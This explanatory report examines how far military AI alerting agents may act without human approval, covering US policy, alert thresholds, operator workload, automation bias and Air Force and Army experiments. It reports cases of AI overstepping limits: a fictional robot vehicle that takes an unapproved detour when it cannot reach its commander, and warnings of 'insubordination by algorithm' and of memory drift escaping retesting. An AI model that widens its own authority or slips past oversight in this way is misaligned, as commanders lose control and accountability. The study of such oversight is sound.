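Scale AI argues that commanders should accept a supervisory role because some attacks will leave no time for approval. The Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx defense systems can already detect, classify and engage incoming weapons faster than any chain of command could respond. Hypersonic missiles and attacks by very large numbers of drones also leave no time for approval. A unit whose communications are jammed can't ask for permission.

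Scale AI would vary software's autonomy according to the mission. Effects that are time-critical, tightly bounded or largely reversible might justify a high degree of autonomy. Targeting individuals, fighting in cities and steps with strategic consequences that could escalate a conflict would probably need a direct human decision, even if that took longer. Scale AI acknowledges that the cases in between are difficult. It also wants decisions to be traceable, and commanders to be able to set objectives, fix limits in advance and intervene.

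Retasking a camera fits this scheme well because the camera can turn back within seconds and a boat may be gone by the time a manager answers.

Scale AI's white paper also describes a small real example of graded delegation. In 2020 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tested computer vision on the cameras that guard military bases. The models spotted intruders at least as well as people did in bright daylight and full darkness, but much less well at dawn and dusk. The centre advised bases that they could halve the number of guards by day and at night, but that at dawn and dusk or in bad weather they should use maximum staffing and even turn the system off. This supports grading delegation by measured performance under particular conditions. A scheme based on mission type would have missed the difference, because the mission was the same all day.

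Speed is a weaker reason for letting an agent change posture than for letting it fire weapons. A ship's gun has seconds to stop a missile, while a commander considering a higher warning condition for a whole theatre will often have longer. Scale AI's criteria can also support either autonomy or a human decision for the same action. Switching on a silent radar may be urgent, and the crew can switch it off again, which favours autonomy. But an opponent may record the signal and treat it as preparation for an attack, which favours a human decision. Scale AI does not say which consideration should take priority.

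Supervision also takes time. In the scenario about reassigning units, Richard and colleagues note that officers have the least time to intervene when operations are moving fastest. A human on the loop therefore offers the least protection in the situations that Scale AI uses to justify it. In those situations, the commander's real decision is what limit to set on the agent beforehand.

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a later paper on doctrine, is more precise. It proposes that the US military move beyond "in the loop" and "on the loop" and define three levels of authority: advise, recommend and orchestrate. The level would depend on the function, the echelon and the consequences. For example, an agent on a ship might orchestrate the ship's own cameras but only recommend a change in the theatre's warning condition. Officers could record these differences in an authority matrix, one of the products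 Scale AI wants from military exercises.

This is an improvement because it sets authority for each decision instead of for a whole system. It would also give a unit with poor communications narrower tools than a well-connected headquarters, along with clear fallback modes. But Scale AI does not define the three levels. An agent that "orchestrates" sensors might move them freely, or it might only arrange movements that a manager has approved.

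The company's examples again do not settle who decides posture. It expects planning, surveillance fusion, logistics and battle management to use more machine support sooner, and lethal or strategically escalatory functions to need more human judgement. A move to "weapons free" is part of battle management, but it could also be lethal and escalatory. Permission for an agent to combine surveillance reports should not imply permission to move the sensors that produce them.

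Hepworth and colleagues propose delegating to capable machines in a similar way to how armies already delegate to people. Under mission command, a leader states the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. They summarise their approach as "human command, AI-supported control". They are responding to the older idea of meaningful human control, which they define as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene. Constant oversight needs a constant communications link, which an enemy can attack. Such oversight can also remove the speed that made the system worth using.

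They illustrate their alternative with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden from view. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would lengthen the journey by more than 5%. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey. This is within the 5% limit, so the vehicle informs the commander and carries on.

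Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only suitable detour would add 7%, so the vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves it. The vehicle delivers the soldier to the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as the disciplined initiative of a good human subordinate, but it also shows the main weakness of the approach. The commander set a limit but gave no instruction for what to do if the limit was reached and nobody answered, so the software gave itself more freedom. That is probably the right choice for an ambulance with a dying patient, but it could be disastrous for an agent trying to put missile crews on short notice. An enemy could feed the agent false data and jam its communications, which would increase its authority when it was most likely to be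 wrong.

When an air-defence unit loses contact with headquarters, its own commander is still accountable. An agent that loses contact needs an equivalent fallback, such as holding the current posture and alerting the nearest officer with authority. Hepworth and colleagues note that the researcher Kate Devitt has proposed writing such instructions in advance, modelled on the directives patients leave about their medical care.

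There is also little evidence that machines can follow mission command. In a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" on whether machines could meet the requirements for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues changed all four answers to yes, though they qualified those on shared understanding and initiative. They based these changes largely on their fictional vehicle. They agree with Bunker that mutual trust does not apply to machines.

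Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, goes further and calls agents subordinates. He proposes qualifying them on real missions and placing them under commanders who hold all the authority and own all the risk, because giving an agent a job does not make it accountable the way it does a person. His practical experience comes from running dozens of agents in his basement, as a hobby, to find underpriced computer hardware.

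Nichols also cites test results that weaken the comparison between agents and human subordinates. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who sees a sergeant do a hard job well can usually trust the sergeant with an easy one, but needs separate evidence for each task delegated to an agent.

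Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, object to making agents the main drivers of command. They argue that an AI system can exceed the commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or anticipated, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". They also argue that part of a commander's value is the ability to slow things down, and worry that two sides' automated systems could react to each other until events moved beyond human understanding or control.

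Their strongest point is about accountability. Militaries need records of which data led to a system's recommendation, but even a perfect record explains only how the system reached it. Someone still has to justify the action, and consider what else the force could have done and whom it might have harmed.

A supporter of delegation can reply that a person can justify an agent's actions in advance. An officer who allows an agent to turn a camera towards any unidentified boat within five miles can defend that rule, and nobody needs a new moral argument each time the camera moves. This reply works well for frequent, similar, low-stakes decisions but poorly for putting missile crews on short notice during a crisis, because the justification then depends on how the opponent will read the move that day. Annett and Giordano offer no test or case history, so their essay identifies a risk without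 showing how likely it is.

These writers could probably all accept an agent that moves a camera not assigned to another task, within limits set by a named officer. They would disagree more over an agent that reaches its limit, cannot contact anyone and has reason to think an attack is coming.

### What the rules cover

The main US policy on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in January 2023. Under this policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). People who authorise or operate such weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Interfaces must make clear which actions the system will perform and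 which the operator must perform.

The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. These include weapons whose software finds possible targets, alerts the operator to them and ranks them. An alerting agent built into a missile battery could be covered. An agent that watches a strait and redirects unarmed drones would not be, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons.

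The directive already allows more delegation where time is short. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts from these reviews some supervised systems that defend occupied bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The exemption resembles Scale AI's proposal for graded delegation, but it applies only to weapons.

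The directive is due to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced the Biden administration's main memorandum on AI in national security, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). It also ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported a 90-day limit, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued the new version.

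Rewriting the directive could matter even if no weapon changes. Tan notes that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy. The operator's role then depends on a rule, which officials can change faster than engineers can rebuild a weapon. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what he would do to reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.

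The memorandum covers much more than weapons. It gives responsibility for AI use to the military chain of command instead of outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their technology, which reduces suppliers' formal say over military use. But the chain of command includes everyone from the president to a junior officer, so a watch officer cannot tell from this principle whether to let an agent move a drone.

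Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but both chambers would have to pass them and the president would have to sign them before they became law. Provisions that apply only to autonomous weapons would leave the retasking of unarmed sensors to existing doctrine.

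The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has the widest scope. It covers military AI generally, and the State Department's explanation mentions decision support and the collection and fusion of surveillance data. Endorsing states agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that staff should learn the limits of their systems and the danger of automation bias, and that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and it leaves each state to decide who may approve what.

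Statements on nuclear weapons are firmer but narrower. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An agent could filter missile warnings without breaking that commitment as long as a person made the final decision, even if the agent left out evidence that would have changed that person's mind.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover an agent that assesses a suspected launch, and perhaps one that decides which sensor should check it. An early draft of the Political Declaration contained similar language, but the version other states endorsed in November 2023 did not.

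| Rule or statement | Main subject | Does it reach retasking? | Does it reach posture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Not for unarmed sensors | Only where the change affects how such a weapon operates |
| Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | AI across US national security agencies | Yes, through general accountability | Yes, through general accountability |
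| Political Declaration | All military AI; not legally binding | Yes, through general duties | Yes, through general duties |
| Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Actions that inform or execute nuclear decisions | Only for sensors critical to such a decision | Only for actions critical to such a decision |
| Surveillance and air-defence doctrine | Existing military tasks | Yes, it names the managers | Yes, it names the commanders |

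Only the doctrine in the last row specifies which officer may make a particular decision about sensors or readiness, and it was written with human staff in mind. A force could therefore comply with every AI policy in the table without deciding whether its agent has a collection manager's authority.

### What Autonomous Warfare Command would own

Hegseth proposed a new command for autonomous systems in a speech at Quantico on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Creating it requires authorisation from Congress. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo of 30 November with the timetable, as reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, send the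 president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate the authorities already available, according to the memo.

The command's approved mission is to work with the services and industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, which would have some of the same powers to buy equipment as the Army or Navy. The officials running the project are also to direct the services on creating careers in robotics.

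That mission is mostly to supply forces. It does not mention alerting agents and does not transfer authority over surveillance tasking or air-defence posture. If a drone from the new command joined the force in the strait, the commanders there would presumably still decide where it went.

The new command could influence delegation indirectly, through the drones it buys. Whoever buys a drone can specify whether it accepts orders from software, which orders need a person's confirmation and what it does when it loses contact. If the command settled these points for thousands of drones, theatre commanders might receive equipment for which someone else had already decided much of what to delegate. They would need to be able to change those settings, or at least know them.

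### Who sets the alert thresholds

None of the AI policies above specifies who may set the threshold at which an agent sends an alert. Setting it can change what a commander gets to decide, even though it can look like a technical adjustment.

The hypothetical force receives about 42 alerts a day and checks each one with an independent second sensor. The second sensor fails to confirm about 38 of them, but each of those still has roughly a 0.25% chance of being a real threat, so they stay on the list when the notification threshold is 0.1%. If a tired watch officer raises the threshold to 1%, those 38 alerts disappear from the list, including about one real threat every ten or eleven days.

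The officer has also changed the force's policy on risk. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.1% means that a missed attack counts as 999 times as harmful as a needless message, while a threshold of 1% means that it counts as only 99 times as harmful. A commander might well prefer 1% if the watch is overloaded, but the commander, not the officer, should make that choice.

Existing doctrine suggests that whoever may order an action should also control the threshold at which an agent takes or recommends it. The collection operations manager would set the threshold for moving a drone, within that manager's delegated powers. The area air defence commander, or a subordinate with the same authority, would set the threshold for recommending a higher warning condition. A watch officer could adjust the threshold for ordinary messages within a range the commander had approved, and staff would record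 each change, as British procedure already requires for dynamic tasking decisions.

Software developers would have no authority to change the alert thresholds, but they could still change which contacts trigger an alert. Suppose an agent gives a certain kind of contact a 1.2% chance of being a threat, and the threshold is 1%. After an update, the agent gives the same contact a 0.8% chance, so it no longer triggers an alert even though the threshold is unchanged. The new estimate may be more accurate, or the update may have made the agent worse at recognising that kind of boat. The officer with authority over the threshold therefore also needs the right to see how an update changes the alerts and to refuse the update.

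An agent with a lasting memory can change in the same way without any update. Scale AI describes Agentic Alerting as having tunable thresholds and continuously updated models, and designs its agents to retain information over long operations. Richard and colleagues warn that militaries usually retest software when someone declares a change to it. If the agent's accumulated memory alters its estimates while the version number stays the same, that procedure would not trigger a new test, and the commander would not learn from it that the threshold now lets different contacts through.

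## How the operator's job changes when alerts arrive already sorted

A watch officer without an agent spends much of each hour opening alerts and dismissing the harmless ones. An agent filters out most of those before they reach the officer, who works on the cases the agent couldn't settle. Scale AI describes this change as moving from managing backlogs to managing decisions. Simple arithmetic shows how much time it saves and what the drawbacks are.

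### An hour on watch, before and after

Suppose a busy watch receives 40 alerts an hour and the officer needs 2 minutes for each. One person can clear only 30 an hour, so the backlog grows by 10 every hour. After an eight-hour watch, 80 alerts are waiting, and the relieving officer would need 2 hours and 40 minutes to clear them even if no more came in.

Suppose an agent closes 30 of the 40 alerts and passes on the 10 hardest. The officer's work falls by less than three-quarters, because the agent has closed the quick ones. If the remaining alerts take 5 minutes each on average, the officer has 50 minutes of work an hour and can keep up.

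Keeping up is not the same as answering promptly, because alerts tend to arrive in bunches. The simplest queue model assumes one officer, alerts arriving at random and review times that vary randomly around their average. If λ alerts arrive each hour and the officer can handle μ, the average time in hours from arrival to decision is

1 ÷ (μ − λ)

An officer who spends an average of 5 minutes on each alert can handle 12 an hour. If 10 arrive each hour, the average time from an alert's arrival until the officer finishes with it is 1 ÷ (12 − 10), or half an hour, and about one alert in seven takes more than an hour. If 6 arrive each hour, the average drops to 10 minutes, and only about one in 400 takes more than an hour.

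| Illustrative watch | No agent | Agent passes on 10 an hour | Agent passes on 6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of work arriving each hour | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Average time from arrival to decision | Keeps growing | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Alerts each hour that no person reads | 10, left in the backlog | 30, closed by the agent | 34, closed by the agent |

Reducing the officer's work from 50 minutes an hour to 30 cuts the delay by two-thirds. The officer then looks idle half the time, but that free time makes quick answers possible.

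Ranking the alerts shortens the wait for some and lengthens it for others. If the agent marks 2 of the 10 as urgent and the officer always takes those next, then in the same model urgent alerts get a decision in 10 minutes on average and the others in 35, while the overall average stays at 30. A real attack that the agent ranks as routine would wait an average of 5 minutes longer than in an unranked queue.

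The agent also closes 30 alerts an hour that nobody sees, but the overloaded officer left alerts unread too. An officer who reads 30 of every 40 alerts in no particular order sees 75% of the real threats. If the agent passes on more than 75% of the real threats, fewer will be missed, as long as the officer is equally good at recognising a threat either way. That standard is not demanding, which is a strong argument for letting software sort the queue.

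An officer can see a backlog of alerts and call for help or warn the commander that the picture is incomplete, but when an agent closes alerts, the screen just looks quiet. An agent's mistakes also tend to repeat. If it misjudges small wooden boats, it may close every alert about them, and an enemy who notices can send more such boats.

### Taking over when the agent fails

Officers who have opened 30 alerts an hour for months know which ferries run late and which fishing crews switch off their transponders. They learn less of this when the agent shows them only the doubtful cases, yet they need that knowledge most when the agent fails.

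Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people an expert system to help with a navigation task, then made the system fail. Poor situation awareness, meaning a weak grasp of what was happening and what would probably happen next, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had been watching passively instead of working through the problem. Richard and colleagues expect that officers supervising agents will likewise notice failures later and need time to work out what is going on before they can intervene.

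Later experiments mostly point the same way. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. "DOA" is the degree of automation, or how much of a task the software does. The meta-analysis found that with more automation, people performed better and had less work while the software functioned, but they knew less about the situation and did worse when the software failed. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

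More automation went with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51) but worse performance after a failure (−0.34). The trade-off was sharpest in experiments where the software chose actions as well as analysing information. The correlations there were 0.68 and −0.90, although the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. An alerting agent chooses actions when it picks a sensor or recommends a change in posture. An agent that only sorts and explains alerts may therefore leave the officer better prepared to take over.

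Most of the participants were students, and professionals might do better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the plant failed in that study, while the software helping the operators kept working. The study also didn't measure routine performance, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. Wickens and colleagues still accept that it is unclear how far the effect applies in real workplaces.

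Software that keeps working should help a crew deal with a broken valve, just as a working agent should help a watch officer deal with an attack. The nuclear study is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the agent itself misses the attack.

The laboratory failures may also have been easier to handle than real ones. In the experiments that measured recovery, the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. An agent that misses a boat keeps running, so the officer may not realise it has failed.

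Giving people part of the work can help, depending on which part. In the 30-person experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people who no longer carried out the task themselves recovered less well from failures. But when people and software generated options together, they did worse than either did alone.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) reports better results from asking less of operators. Software suggested a route and gave figures showing how good it was. People who had to interact with those figures understood the situation better and performed better than people who only looked at the suggestion, though they found the experience less pleasant. The software made errors that novices could detect, so the benefit might be smaller for the subtle mistakes a watch officer would face.

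### How many agents one officer can supervise

A headquarters with one agent will probably soon have several, perhaps watching the sea, the air and its own networks. If each agent runs for N minutes before it needs attention, and then needs I minutes of it, one officer can supervise at most

(N + I) ÷ I

agents. With 18 minutes of independent work and 2 minutes of attention, the limit is 10. But this assumes that the agents take turns. In an attack all ten might need attention at once, and the last would wait 18 minutes. A number that works on a quiet night could be much too high in a battle.

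Richard and colleagues cite studies of people supervising vehicles and robots in which oversight got worse as one operator took on more machines under time pressure. Available time was one of the best predictors of how well an operator took over, and often mattered more than experience. In their scenario about allocating forces, the number of items each officer monitors depends on how fast the system produces them, regardless of staff size.

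Software can help an operator manage more drones, but the measured gains are modest. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested an agent that told drone operators what to do next. Operators found 20% more targets with the agent. They estimated that they could manage 7.54 drones with it and 6.83 without it. The advice also gave them extra tasks.

Operators' reports of easier work need similar caution. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), people using drones to assess casualties reported less mental demand, effort and frustration when an AI system helped them. That benefits tired watch officers, but an officer who has stopped checking the agent's work would also report less effort.

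An officer under pressure can also keep up by checking each alert less carefully. To hold the average delay at 10 minutes, the officer in the queue model would have to cut each review from 5 minutes to 3.75 with 10 alerts an hour, and to about 2.3 with 20. Reviews would become less careful without anyone ordering it, and the officer would still be recorded as meeting the target.

When officers review recommendations in a hurry, approving them can become a habit, and automation bias makes that more likely. A high approval rate can therefore reflect habit as well as reliable recommendations, so Richard and colleagues want forces to record which recommendations officers reject and why.

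### Handing over the watch

At the end of a watch, the outgoing officer tells the relief what has happened and what still looks odd. An agent with a lasting memory could do much of this by keeping the picture up to date across watches. But Richard and colleagues warn that the relief inherits the agent's inferences along with its observations.

Suppose that at one in the morning a radar picks up a small contact with no transponder, and the agent judges from its speed that it is probably a fishing boat. Two watches later, the screen labels the contact "fishing boat," without the "probably," and the officer who would have remembered the doubt is asleep. The agent then cites that label as a reason to think that the vessel alongside is harmless, though no sensor has confirmed either conclusion.

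Clearing the agent's memory at each handover would remove old inferences, but also the continuity that made the agent useful. The agent should instead show when a sensor last observed each contact and mark its own conclusions as conclusions. The outgoing officer would still need to brief the relief in person, particularly on contacts where the officer disagreed with the agent, and should include the number of alerts the agent closed during the watch.

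### What the US Air Force experiments measured

The US Air Force has published some of the few results from military staff working with such tools. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The 2025 experiments tested how people choose a response, the step after an alert, so they do not show whether software would spot a threat.

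In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, described a role very like that of an officer with an alerting agent. For a human on the loop, he said, the computer does all the recommending, triaging, prioritising and sequencing, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". His team has mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control to work out which ones software could take on.

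The first experiment, in April 2025, covered deciding which actions against a contact were possible, permissible and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the new tools. With the tools, they took a seventh of the time on average. The software produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to people's. Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the sevenfold speedup, but probably not all of it. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools.

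The second experiment, that July, was on matching weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported recommendations in under ten seconds, 30 times as many options as people produced alone, and accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

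Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the software wrote 10 plans in about eight seconds while people wrote 3 in about 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

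Those eight seconds do not include the time a person needs to check the plans. At two minutes each, an officer would take 20 minutes to check all ten, while the staff wrote their three in 16. To match the staff's time, the officer would have to check each plan in about 95 seconds or stop at the first good one. Checking 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. Software would have to choose which ones anyone saw, so the officer would again depend on a list already sorted by software.

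American, Canadian and British operators took part in the third experiment, which was under way in September 2025 and covered complete courses of action. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced options in less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people, and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable, compared with 48% of people's.

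This compares the best tool with typical human performance, and the Air Force did not publish a figure for the average tool. Breaking Defense (2026) reported more carefully that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans. The simulation also had limits, so the organisers introduced weather by hand, through events such as airfield closures. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the tools had stopped sending infrared weapons into cloud.

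Even so, if people working alone under pressure produce viable options only half the time, a tool that makes some mistakes could improve the result. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The benefit depends on whether operators find what is wrong or missing in such outputs, and the Air Force has not published how often they did.

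The experiments continued in 2026, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported on the latest in September. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a Space Force member leading a joint crew through scenarios in which even the rules of engagement changed. Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". The Air Force gave no figures for speed or errors this time, and did not say whether operators used the freed attention to check the software or to take on more work.

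### Sorting alerts on computer networks

Computer security teams already receive more alerts than their staff can read. The security centre in the earlier discussion of base rates received at least 24,000 a day. Reading them all at 2 minutes each would take 800 hours, or a hundred people working eight-hour shifts, to find two or three real attacks. A centre like that has to let software sort the queue and can only choose how closely to supervise the sorting.

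US Army Cyber Command is introducing agents into this work in stages. Its Task Force Lexington began in April 2026 with a few roles, such as data engineer, and has since designed an entire network defence team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The agents start in a sandbox, a test environment separate from the live network. Human operators check the agents' work and retrain them before moving on to the next task, and the command gradually loosens the limits on what the agents may do.

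Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none of its agents had strayed beyond their limits. That is reassuring, but an agent could stay within its limits and still close the wrong alerts, and Eubank gave no figures for missed attacks or false alarms. The staged approach also depends on people who know the work well enough to correct the agents, and those people will do less of the work themselves as the agents' limits loosen.

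### Lost practice and smaller staffs

Officers also learn from handling routine alerts. The officer without an agent reads 240 alerts in an eight-hour watch, while an officer whose agent passes on 6 an hour reads 48. Today's experienced officers learned what normal traffic looks like before the agent arrived, so a headquarters may not notice any loss of skill for years. Their successors will have seen mostly hard cases, already sorted and explained.

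Two kinds of training could help. Officers could regularly stand a watch without the agent, and instructors could make the agent miss something during an exercise without warning anyone. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis exposed people to a failure during training, so the meta-analysis gives no estimate of how much that would help. Henley considered it an advantage that the first DASH tools needed little training. Brief training may be enough to learn how to use a tool, but learning how it fails takes longer.

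Some proposals would use the time saved to cut staff. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the US military should replace its large headquarters staffs, which follow a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, with smaller ones that rely on AI. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, and the Pentagon's AI office funded the report. Jensen and Strohmeyer compare three designs and conclude that the design they call Adaptive is the most effective and resilient. They say that officers must still be able to verify recommendations and take control if networks fail.

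Those two aims conflict. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China to attack American decision networks with cyber operations, electronic warfare and long-range strikes, so a small staff could lose its agents when it needs them most. In the queue example, two officers without an agent could clear 60 alerts an hour when 40 arrive. With an agent passing on 10 an hour, one officer can keep up, and the second looks unnecessary. If the headquarters removes the second officer and the agent then fails, the backlog grows by 10 an hour again, and the remaining officer is out of practice.

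The second officer is useful even when the agent is working properly. If two officers share the 10 alerts an hour, each is busy for only 25 minutes of the hour, but the average time from arrival to decision falls from 30 minutes to about 6. A headquarters that set staffing by how busy officers looked would cut the second post, and the average would go back up to 30 minutes.

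## Why people over-trust ranked and explained alerts

An officer with enough time to check every alert can still trust the agent too much. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong alert, such as sending a helicopter after a harmless fishing boat because the agent ranked it first. An error of omission is missing a threat, such as an attack craft, because the agent did not flag it.

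Most omissions on watch would involve evidence that somebody could have found. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a weak and a strong form of the bias. In the weak form, people follow a system's cues "(or its silence)" without consulting contrary evidence they could easily check. For example, an operator might leave a radar feed closed because the alert list is empty. In the strong form, people know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway.

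### How ranking hides what the agent missed

A ranked list looks complete, so an officer can easily overlook a contact that the system missed. The list gives the officer nothing to check for that contact, whereas a wrong alert at least comes with a track and perhaps an image.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments, two of which bear on the difference between false alarms and missed targets. Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing a computer aid's misses than its false alarms. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong AI scores to 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The less experienced radiologists more often accepted a risk category that was too high, but errors of omission were about equally common at every level of experience. If watch officers are similar, years at sea will help them dismiss bad alerts but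 won't help them notice when the system has failed to raise one.

With a ranked alert, the officer sees the agent's opinion before the evidence. Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge a defendant's guilt with support from an AI. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

A single score can discourage people from looking further. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people choose job candidates from a dashboard. Those who saw one overall matching score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. Their decisions were about as good, so a summary score may do little harm when it is right, but an officer given a wrong score will have seen less of the evidence that could reveal the mistake.

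According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), models given a specific task leave out hazards they would otherwise report. An agent set to find fast attack boats might therefore send no alert about a drifting mine, even if the same model could recognise one. The paper adds that a person who trusts the system is badly placed to notice what it leaves out.

Experience may make over-trust worse. In the example of a force that sees 2,000 contacts a day, most alerts are false, so an officer may get used to this and ignore a real one. The detector misses a threat only once in ten days, so about 99.995% of unflagged contacts are harmless, and the officer may also have little reason to open the raw feed.

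### Why accurate agents get less scrutiny

Making an agent more accurate can increase over-trust. According to a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

People probably over-trust alerts partly because checking them turns up fewer mistakes when the agent is more accurate. An officer who checks 100 recommendations will find about ten mistakes if the agent is right 90% of the time, but only about one if it is right 99% of the time. The other 99 checks can seem like a waste of time.

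The more accurate agent may still be the better choice, even if officers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose the first agent makes 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations and officers catch half of them, while the second makes only one and officers have a one-in-ten chance of catching it. On average, five wrong recommendations get past the officers with the first agent and 0.9 with the second. The force makes fewer mistakes with the second agent, but its officers provide much less protection, so an enemy who found a way to cause that agent's mistakes would usually get them past the officers.

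In an experiment with 45 people and reconnaissance photographs, Duan and colleagues found that participants transferred trust from one AI system to the next, which people rarely do with human teammates. A watch officer with good reason to trust the shipping agent might therefore trust a new aircraft agent just as much before there is evidence that it is reliable.

Danger does not necessarily make people warier. Sato and colleagues had 40 people monitor an alerting system that was right 70% of the time. The high-risk group trusted it more, especially when they were busy. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review as a whole that risk does not significantly influence automation bias, so the result of this small study may not generalise.

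Whether an officer trusts an alerting agent too much depends on how accurate the agent is. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody can calibrate an operator's reliance without a defined performance baseline. No public baseline exists for a military alerting agent, so an officer may have little evidence to judge it by except a description of how well somebody tested it.

### The West Point experiment

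Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to such descriptions. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the comparison group had attended university and was 25 or younger.

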